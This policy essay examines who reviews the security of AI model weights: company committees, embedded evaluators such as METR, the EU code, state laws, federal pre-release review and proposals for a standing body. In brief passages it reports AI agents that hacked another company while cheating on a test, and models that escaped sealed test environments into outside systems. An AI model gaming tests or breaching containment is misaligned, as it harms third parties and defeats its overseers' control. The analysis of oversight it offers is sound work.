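Part-time experts, such as people who defend large cloud services, know from recent work which protections fail in practice, and a government salary might not attract them to a full-time post. But they have other jobs, and the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), whose members were part-time, completed only three reviews in about three years. Barring members from cases that involve their competitors or customers reduces conflicts of interest, but in a field with only a few leading companies it may exclude everyone who understands the case.

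Full-time staff can return to a site often enough to notice changes, and those with security clearances can read intelligence about attackers. Full-time staff also keep a body working when its leadership is missing. The CSRB's inquiry ended when its members left, but the DNFSB's staff were still visiting plants in 2026 with one board member in office. The DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026), which covers one visit, also records the staff's meeting with the field office's lawyer about the refusals.

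A permanent staff can become slow and inward-looking. GAO found that almost 60% of the DNFSB's roughly 150 internal directives were overdue for review at the end of 2024. The DNFSB's staff engagement and satisfaction score was about 39 out of 100 in 2017, though it rose to 70 by 2024. Missed internal reviews, departures of technical staff and identical criticisms of very different designs would be early signs of trouble.

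A review body works better with both a cleared, full-time staff and a rotating group of outside experts than with either alone. The staff can examine systems and keep the records, while the outside experts question its conclusions. The staff should choose the systems to review, because outside experts with industry jobs have commercial reasons to prefer some targets over others.

### Secret findings and a public verdict

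The CSRB could describe Microsoft's failures in public because the attackers already knew about them. Reviewers of an unresolved design often cannot do this. If they reveal that two encryption devices share a flawed component, they may tell a foreign intelligence service where to look. They can instead give the details to the operator and a few cleared officials, and publish only a verdict, such as whether the system may operate and until when.

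Publishing only a short verdict puts some public pressure on the operator without giving an attacker a plan. But outsiders cannot check the verdict, and a government may use secrecy to avoid embarrassment as well as to hide a vulnerability. Readers can also misunderstand a short verdict, as with the British board's "limited assurance" about Huawei.

The privacy board explained secret matters in public. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, it described how the government collected records of most Americans' telephone calls and how officials had interpreted the law to permit this. This was easier because Snowden had already revealed that the programme existed. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015. The board's 2023 report on another surveillance law may be a better precedent. Three members signed it, and the other two published their own analysis and recommendations. Readers could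 see that the experts disagreed, which would be useful when no test can settle whether a design is secure.

Some facts about a review are safe to publish even when the findings are not. Lee's July letter lists each refused request, the reason the board needed the information and the department's explanation, without describing how any weapon works. A security review body could similarly publish the number of serious findings still open, the age of the oldest, any overdue replies and any refusal of access. This list would help legislators see whether the operator was cooperating while revealing little to a foreign spy.

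## Who reviews model weight security today

Suppose an AI company decides in December 2026 to train its next model at two sites joined by a fast encrypted link. Its engineers put two encryptors in series at each end, but cannot show that the pair would withstand attacks by the strongest states. The company's security team approves the design. A company director, a paid auditor, an outside evaluator based at the company, a European official or an NSA analyst might then examine it, but few if any of them clearly have both the right to see the plans and the power to decide whether the company may switch on the link.

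### Directors, auditors and company policies

At OpenAI, a committee of directors oversees safety and security. According to heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body*, the company reorganised this Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and the committee could block a model's release over safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general with expertise in cybersecurity. heise online questioned the committee's independence because all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. By contrast, the members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed online content, hold no other position at Meta.

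Directors can overrule a security team, and someone like Nakasone could probably understand an argument about encryptors. But directors are also responsible for the company's business, which a refusal would delay, so they are in much the same position as the federal authorising official. The power to stop a release also would not let them control the link, because the company would use the link during training, months before any release, and might keep the finished model for its own staff.

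OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to the committee, which is now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and to the directors of OpenAI Ireland. The framework includes no step at which the committee receives a data centre's security design, though committee members could presumably ask for one.

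OpenAI encrypts its weights in storage and in transit. It requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access, and limits the rate at which people and software can use the model's interfaces. Outsiders check some of these protections through penetration tests, SOC 2 Type II audits and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Ordinary companies use the same two standards. An auditor applying them might discover that one encryptor had missed an update, but neither standard specifies that the defenses must withstand a state with a $1 billion budget.

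OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a dangerous capability threshold when it could not rule this out, but its framework has no similar rule for treating an unproven defence as inadequate. The company itself decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group. It "may solicit" the views of outside experts, but does not have to.

Most other leading developers also promise to protect weights. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all but Naver's covered weight security. The companies generally promise stronger protection as their models become more dangerous, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced, and version 3.0 of Google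 DeepMind's, so it is unclear whether either company's current policy gives an outsider any role in checking weight security.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

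A study of written commitments by twelve AI companies found that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent". The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Employees would fill both roles, so many companies had not documented even the checks they could run without outsiders. Actual practice may differ from the written commitments, and a company may have an auditor it does not mention. Still, a company that copied the best governance commitment from each of its peers would have scored 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, which suggests that much of the gap comes from choice rather than technical difficulty.

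### What embedded evaluators may inspect

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and follows its safety practices, and to report incidents. They are also to help assess the alignment of models (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and of the processes that train them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the pledge. OpenAI made a similar commitment days after Anthropic's.

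This pledge could be read broadly to cover the link between the two sites, since an evaluator who verifies a company's commitments should check how it protects weights if it has committed to protecting them. It could also be read more narrowly, with the evaluators studying only the models and how the company tests them. The terms that have since become public do not settle which reading is right.

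Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving the promised access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

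Model architecture is the model's internal layout, which is different from the security architecture that protects the model. The exclusion would therefore not prevent METR from examining the link.

Other details give mixed evidence on whether METR's access covers weight security. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's view, evaluators need to know how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work. "Safeguards" could include weight protection, or it could mean only the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. A company that restricts its security plans to people who need them would probably not show such a colleague how it manages the keys to the link.

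Reuters does not mention weight security in its account of the terms. The evaluators' main subjects are the models and the company's safety practices. They might examine weight security as part of this work, for example when a risk report relies on a claim about theft, but it is not established that they have a right to do so.

They may also lack the right skills. Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise in assessing models, including recognising one that only pretends to share its developers' aims, but this is little help in judging an encryptor or a shielded room. Anthropic's other evaluators have similar assignments. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is to evaluate models, test them with attacks and check whether they behave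 as intended, among other work.

Investigations of escaped models come closer to a review of weight security. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then entered other organisations' systems. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, documented the first incident, and METR was investigating Anthropic's in October. Finding out how a model left a sealed environment may reveal a gap that a thief could also use. But these investigations begin after a failure and cover only the route that one model took.

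### Control over the evaluators

Reuters reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic can redact information from METR's reports only if it falls into narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

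These rights would be useful in a security review, where much of the detail has to stay secret. METR could publish that it had examined a link and doubted its safety, even if Anthropic removed the reasons, and it could complain if Anthropic removed too much.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which relies on unnamed sources, as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

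The companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. This would reduce leaks, but reviewers of security designs learn a lot from seeing several. For example, a reviewer who had studied three companies' links might notice that all three used encryptors with the same chip.

Anthropic pays one evaluator, Accenture, directly, but has discussed pilots in which non-profit evaluators would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Outsiders have less reason to believe a firm's favourable review of a business partner, even if the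 review is honest.

Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check either, because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism. But nothing in the reported terms prevents Anthropic from revoking METR's authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the arrangement. METR's review is therefore continuous but not standing, by the definition used for the other bodies.

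OpenAI's arrangement was less advanced in October, when the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. This matters for security reviews because engineers often know about a weakness before anyone documents it. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private.

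### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. It contains the most detailed public rules on protecting weights, but a model is exempt from those rules if anyone can already download a more capable one. OpenAI's framework serves as the company's public summary of how it follows the chapter.

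A company that follows the code first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". The code does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company could argue that it does not expect them. If it aimed only to stop criminal gangs, it could truthfully report that the two-site link met that goal.

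It must then adopt a list of protections or explain how its alternatives achieve the same purpose. The list includes:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- encryption of weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage
- limits on how fast data can leave through the interfaces to a model
- background checks on people who might gain access to weights
- confined environments to prevent a model from copying itself out
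- checks of training data for signs of tampering

Several of the code's requirements address the same problems as the SL5 standard but are much weaker. One good device is enough to meet the requirement for encryption on the link. A check for tampering can satisfy the code even though no detector works reliably against a skilled attacker.

The code has stricter requirements for outside review of models than of security. A company must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. For security, the code calls for independent outside validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The company judges its own expertise, and a team that has overlooked a weakness is unlikely to realize that it lacks the skill to find it. The code separately calls for frequent attack exercises,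 but the company can run them itself.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives a written account of their defences. Before placing a model on the EU market, a company must describe its Security Goal, all its protections and how they meet the goal. It must also explain how far those protections follow relevant guidance, such as RAND's study of weight security, and attach any outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality. The AI Office gets the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. For its most capable models, the company sends an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

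The AI Office comes closer to providing a standing review of weight security than any of the company arrangements do. It is permanent, no developer appoints its staff, and it could compare the defences of a dozen companies. But it judges each company's defences from the company's own description, and FedRAMP's experience with Microsoft suggests how much such a description can leave out. If 5 to 15 companies each sent an update every six months, the office would receive 10 to 30 a year, as well as reports on new models. The code's drafters urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. That would be enough to read the reports carefully, though few of those people may know how to assess a shielded building.

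The reporting duty also begins when a company places a model on the market. A company that used the link to train a model for its own researchers might therefore not have to send the AI Office a report on it. This is a serious limit because the SL5 design is meant for such internal use.

If someone steals a model's weights, or the model copies out its own weights, the company must send an initial report within five days of learning that the model was involved in the breach.

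The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against these companies since August 2026. It is unclear how it would treat a design that breaks no rule but that nobody can show to be adequate.

### California and other states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues note that, unlike the European reports, the framework must also cover models a company uses internally. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

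The company therefore writes the standard that the state holds it to. If it promises to use two encryptors from different suppliers and installs one, the state has a case, but a violation is much harder to prove if the promise was to take security measures "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the frameworks they scored. A fine per violation may even encourage vague promises, since precise ones are easier to enforce. Such enforcement can deter a company from ignoring its own rules, but it does not require anyone to judge whether those rules would stop a foreign state.

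New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also deal with oversight of AI developers. The Illinois measure provides for annual audits from 2028. It is unclear whether any of the four would let an outsider examine how weights are protected. Their usefulness for that purpose would depend on who chooses the auditor, whether the audit covers models kept for internal use, and whether the auditor judges the design or only compares it with the company's own framework. An audit limited to that comparison would confirm that the link had two encryptors, as promised, but would not judge the design.

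### Federal review before release

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order instructed a group led by the NSA to develop a framework for examining new models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before its release. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The White House has said it will keep the framework secret.

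The NSA would be well qualified to judge the two-site link, since it already evaluates encryption equipment. But the order concerns access to models, and De Mooy's account does not mention inspecting data centres. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group also asks how a developer protects its weights.

A review thirty days before release would also come too late to change much of the design, because the company would already have chosen its sites, laid the cables and trained the model over them. The NSA could still recommend a different encryptor or a lower limit on outgoing data. But it would be too late to recommend training at a single site, and the weights might already have leaked over the cables.

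The government can also act more forcefully outside this voluntary process. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. The order shows that American officials are willing to interrupt a domestic developer's business, so a power to forbid seems more realistic than it might have a year earlier. But she objects that the government published neither the criteria for such a decision nor a way to challenge it. Developers cannot design their next data centres to avoid a shutdown if they do not know what triggers one.

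De Mooy accepts that some technical details should be secret, but wants the government to publish the thresholds for a review, its maximum length and its outcome. Days after Trump signed the order, however, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that assesses models, to stop publishing its assessments.

In September Trump presented a voluntary accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. An auditor of safety practices might look at weight security, but it is not established whether the accord requires this. It is also not established what role, if any, the government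 body for AI that the administration named in October has in weight security.

NPR also reports that evaluators work without uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. Researchers told NPR that tests of model behaviour often fail to predict what a system will do in the real world. Auditors of weight security would have more established methods for checking ordinary controls, but still no accepted test for the hardest parts of an SL5 design.

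### The arrangements compared

In the table, "architecture" means the security architecture and not the layout of the model. "Not established" marks a point that remains unverified.

| Arrangement | Continuing or one-off | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Sees the architecture? | What it can decide about an unresolved design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Continuing | OpenAI's own directors serve on it | Not established | Not established | It could stop a model's release under its 2024 powers |
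| OpenAI's security auditors and penetration testers | Repeated | Presumably OpenAI | Presumably OpenAI | The parts within the scope of each audit or test | Nothing; they report faults |
| METR at Anthropic | Continuing, while Anthropic allows it | Anthropic | Possibly METR itself | Not established | Nothing; it can publish its doubts |
| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Continuing, at an early stage | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not established | Nothing; its publication rights are narrower than METR's |
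| OpenAI's planned outside assessors | Meant to be continuing | OpenAI | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Outside security reviews under the EU code | Regular, but only if the company's expertise is inadequate | The company | Presumably the company | Depends on what the company commissions | Nothing; available reports go to the AI Office |
| EU AI Office | Continuing | The European Commission | Public funds | In a written description by the company | Not established |
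| California's SB 53 | Continuing duty on developers | The state enforces it | Public funds for enforcement | Not established, beyond the published framework | A fine if the company breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
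| NSA-led group under Executive Order 14409 | Once for each model, before release | The federal government | Presumably public funds | Not established, because the framework is secret | It cannot license or forbid under the order |
| Auditor or evaluator under the White House accord | Not established | Presumably the company | Not established | Not established | Nothing binding, since the accord is voluntary |
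| Government body named in October 2026 | Not established | The federal government | Presumably public funds | Not established | Not established |

The SL5 standard would add no outside reviewer to this list, since a company's own security officer accredits each protected room.

For the two-site link, when each reviewer gets involved matters as much as the reviewer's powers. A committee of directors could question the link before the company signs a contract for the cable, if someone tells the committee that the link exists. An embedded evaluator could do so too, if the company includes the link in the practices the evaluator may examine. An auditor would normally arrive once the equipment is running. The AI Office and the NSA-led group would look only when the company was ready to release a model, perhaps two years after the design was settled. The reviewers least dependent on the company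 therefore arrive when changing the design costs the most, and may not arrive at all if the company doesn't release the model.

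## Whether a standing body should oversee model weight security

No existing arrangement clearly gives an outsider both the right to see how an AI company protects its weights and the power to refuse permission. The case for creating such a reviewer depends on five claims:

1. Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company.
2. A checklist cannot settle whether some security designs are adequate.
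3. Developers have reasons to accept more risk than outsiders would.
4. Attacks change after reviewers approve a design.
5. An outside body can know things that the developer does not.

Someone who accepts only some of these points may want a different remedy. For example, a reader who trusts the developers' motives could ask the government to brief the developers' security teams more often.

### Testing the five claims

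It is hard to dispute that the theft of model weights is permanent, since a developer cannot recall a copied file, but the harm to outsiders is less certain. Stolen weights help a hostile state only if they are better than the models it already has or can download, and that advantage shrinks as other developers catch up. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and suspect that there are more cases, but these thefts do not show that weights have been stolen. The risk to outsiders justifies reviewing a company's strongest unreleased models while they remain ahead, but gives little reason to review the rest.

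An auditor can check most of a company's security against a list, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3. But an auditor can't use a list to determine whether a detector of poisoned data will stop a skilled attacker, or whether two encryptors share a flaw that a foreign service has found. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, separates compliance (whether a developer follows its own published safety framework) from adequacy (whether that framework meets federal minimum standards). It would let accredited private firms judge compliance but never adequacy. Even examiners of adequacy, however, have to rely on judgement when a design is unresolved. Only a few questions at SL5 are of this kind, and reviewers should keep them separate from ordinary faults. The encryption question about GCC High that FedRAMP spent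 years on was an ordinary one, which engineers have established ways to test.

The evidence that developers' incentives lead them to underprotect their models is mostly indirect. Nevo cites an earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, which planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause a mass casualty event. Brundage and colleagues point to the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about self-certification under commercial pressure. But developers also have their own reasons to protect an expensive model. A reviewer could learn more by asking each company which protections its security staff had proposed, what they would have cost, and which ones executives had rejected. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but nobody knows how large the problem is. Officials may be no more cautious than developers, since a government racing a foreign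 rival may want the new model as badly as the company does.

There is good evidence that designs become inadequate after approval. Heartbleed affected software that organisations already trusted, and the NSA keeps a list of once-approved devices that users must retire. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. This supports continuous review, but not necessarily by outsiders, since a company's own security team already watches its systems every day. Outsiders add something only if they hear about attacks that the team does not, or if managers might ignore their own team.

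Outside reviewers may know more about attackers than a company does, though they will rarely know its code as well as the people who wrote it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), lists classified intelligence and cybersecurity expertise among the government capabilities that no private company can replicate. The Institute for Security and Technology, where the SL5 Task Force began, published a commentary on the blueprint under the same title. In it, Khan (2026) objects that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use these capabilities do not yet exist in usable form. She thinks passing on the intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

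Outsiders may also question assumptions that everyone at a company shares. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from test environments. These incidents were containment failures, not weight thefts, but they show that a company can misjudge the boundaries of its own systems.

A body without cleared staff and regular intelligence briefings would know less than the developer about almost everything, so the case for it would rest mainly on incentives, where the evidence is weakest. The five claims support a body with a narrow remit and good access to intelligence. It would review a few companies' strongest models and concentrate on the parts of their security that a checklist can't assess. Most of the objections apply even to a body this narrow.

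### Reviewers as a target and a leak

A foreign intelligence service that wants the model weights of five companies currently has to find weaknesses in five security designs. A review body would keep all five designs in one office, along with its notes on their suspected weaknesses. A disloyal reviewer could therefore be more useful to the service than an engineer at any of the companies.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined this kind of risk for RUSI, a British defence research institute, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in total. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and detailed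 documents, including those on the security architecture.

They found some risk at every level. They rate the risks of theft and accidental exposure as high when outsiders can read a model's internals. For access to the computers that run a model, they rate the risks of stolen credentials and of access continuing past the authorised period as high. They also consider this access the hardest to detect and revoke.

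Trusted outsiders have caused leaks. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens for a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data. Neither case involved a security review. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Google supported their project, which covered private evaluators but not government regulators.

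The best reply is that someone reviewing a security design does not need the weights. Meta's researchers had received the model itself. A review body could ask for the security architecture without the other material that Hurel and colleagues place at the same level. It could also adopt the controls they recommend:

- credentials that expire automatically
- hardware security keys
- work environments from which nobody can export files
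- logs of every session
- background screening of reviewers
- a check of the reviewers' own security before they get access

For the most sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of the review team should read them, on the company's premises.

Suppose 200 employees at each company know enough about its design to betray it. Ten reviewers would raise that number by only 5%, but each reviewer might know five companies' designs. The body could assign separate reviewers to each company, so that a traitor could betray only one company, but it would then be less likely to notice that three companies rely on the same chip.

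None of these controls removes the list of doubts, which the body needs for its work. The body would have to protect that list from the same attackers who target the weights. If a government cannot protect the list, the objection is decisive and the body should not start collecting designs.

### Delay

New models appear every few months, while government agencies can take years to act. Sexton (2026) acknowledges this problem in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, even though he argues for mandatory vetting of models. A company that waits for its reviewers may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Security can also suffer if staff must wait for a board to meet before they can replace a faulty encryptor.

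An SL5 site takes years to build, however, and reviewers who start with the plans can do most of their work during construction. Delay is a more serious problem for existing sites and late changes, where the outcome depends on whether the operator can proceed before the review is finished.

OpenAI proposes that a company may release its model without penalty if the federal evaluator misses a deadline. Khan objects that this would make the requirement weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. ARI, by contrast, argues that further development or deployment should halt until any dispute over the adequacy of a safeguard is resolved.

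Neither rule suits a design that is still in dispute. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer could get its way by waiting. ARI's rule could keep a site closed for years, because the evidence needed to settle the dispute does not exist. A restricted approval with an end date would let some work continue and give both sides a reason to return to the dispute.

### False confidence and shifted blame

After a review board approves a design, the company's executives may stop looking for weaknesses. If someone then steals the weights, the executives can point to the approval. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. A government body can make this worse if companies effectively write its methods. Khan warns that such a body lends "the credibility of government judgment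 to what is effectively industry preference".

A law can keep legal responsibility with the company. Under ARI's blueprint, no examination result gives a developer immunity or a presumption against liability. The board can also state in each approval what it could not establish, for example whether two encryptors share a flaw. But the public version may have to omit these limits, and busy executives may notice only that the board gave its approval.

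Self-certification also creates confidence, even though fewer people have examined the design. It is not known whether staff relax more after an outsider's approval than after their own managers' approval. A board could look for signs that staff have relaxed by counting the weaknesses each company finds and reports by itself before and after an approval, and could visit a company if its count falls sharply.

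### Too few qualified people

Many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they would have to review. Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all would leave too few reviewers. They recommend that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, and that recent employees do only narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Government salaries also make recruiting harder. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million, according to Sexton. Khan thinks CAISI would struggle to compete with industry for scarce experts even with $100 million a year. A review body that recruited the companies' best security staff might make the weights less safe.

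This objection is less serious because there are few companies to review. Khan counts roughly five leading American developers. Reviewing their security designs also takes different skills from testing their models. The body would need experts in encryption, shielded rooms and the risk of disloyal staff, and many of these experts work for intelligence agencies or defence contractors. The 40 specialists in the earlier levy example would cost $12 million a year, which is close to CAISI's whole budget but little for the companies paying the levy. If the body could hire only ten, it could begin with one topic, such as links between sites, and leave ordinary controls to auditors.

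### State control over private research

A government that can refuse permission for a data centre can influence who trains the next model. Its reviewers would learn something about what each company was researching, and might pass it to agencies that want the technology. Officials could also delay a company they dislike by citing security reasons that outsiders cannot check.

Some of this may already have happened. The June 2026 export control order against Anthropic came after another company found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and alerted officials. Sexton says that these officials had not been involved in the model's earlier safety evaluations, and that the administration never explained why it later lifted the restrictions. He asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

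The government already has a crude power to stop a developer, so a statute could limit that power as well as extend it. An emergency order under ARI's blueprint would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A law on weight security could be even narrower, letting the body set conditions on where weights are kept, who can reach them and how fast data may leave, but giving it no say over what a company researches. It could also forbid reviewers to share research with other agencies.

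Private auditors would also limit state power, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues prefer them. But private firms have less access to the classified intelligence that makes outside review worthwhile. Courts offer only partial protection, because a company cannot easily answer evidence it is not allowed to see. No proposal fully removes the risk of abuse, and a government with a record of punishing companies for political reasons would be a poor choice to run such a body.

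### Capture and abolition

Reviewers who come from AI companies may hope to return to them. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is open to influence from the most technically skilled party before it. If the body resists, a president may be able to dismiss its members, as happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could leave the country with no such body.

To guard against capture, ARI proposes rotating examination teams and restricting moves between examiners and developers. It would also have developers pay private verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. But with rotation, a security examiner may have to leave just as she begins to understand a site. Replacing a third of the team each year would preserve more of its knowledge.

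Time-limited approvals would give the body some protection against abolition. Companies would lose permission to operate if nobody could renew their approvals, so they would have a reason to lobby for the body's survival. But a president could then shut down an industry by leaving the body's seats empty. To reduce that risk, the law could allow a named official to extend existing approvals once, for six months, without loosening any condition.

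### What the published proposals cover

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors, supervised by a non-profit body whose standards the government would approve. The auditors would examine whole companies, including the risk of weight theft, because an audit of a company's public interface alone would miss exposed weight storage. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and some of them work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR.

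| Level | Engagement | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, on one system | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, on one or more systems and the company's practices | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
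| AAL-3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Tampered hardware, and deception that defeats the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | New methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in well-studied encryption |

AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for advanced AI, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 resemble standing review. At AAL-3, auditors would watch major decisions as a company made them, including exceptions to safety rules, and their certificates would lapse automatically after a material change. The auditors could withhold or downgrade a conclusion but could not stop a system. Even AAL-4 would leave some uncertainty about an encrypted link.

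Nevo deals most directly with security design. In his sprint towards SL5, federal agencies would fund research on hardware and software, build small pilot sites that run finished models, and later build full-scale, government-owned data centres for tens of billions of dollars. He proposes no review board, but teams led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials. Companies would have to repair critical findings quickly. These attacks would be much more realistic than commercial penetration tests, but they could not show that a design was safe. If the government also owned the data centre, the agencies testing it would be part of the same government that wanted the project finished.

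ARI comes closest to proposing a standing body with real power. Government examiners would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The rules would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. They would also cover models used only internally. The examiners would cover five areas of risk, all concerning what models can do, such as helping to make weapons or escaping human control. Weight security is not one of the five, although the regulator could add it.

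Sexton wants mandatory vetting of models before release, either by CAISI or by federally licensed private verifiers. The vetting would continue after release and could block a model, but it would assess whether the model is safe to release, so a company could pass with badly protected weights.

OpenAI's blueprint has one sentence on weight security, which would require companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders. Under the blueprint, certified private assessors would also periodically examine advanced developers, with model security among the first priorities. CAISI would become permanent and could recommend changes, but could not block a model's release. Khan asks why private assessors should do this work. FedRAMP uses them because it has too many products for government staff to handle, but government staff could assess a handful of developers.

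| Proposal | Would it create a standing body? | Would it cover security design? | Could the reviewers stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes, to supervise auditors; the audits themselves become continuous at AAL-3 | Yes | No |
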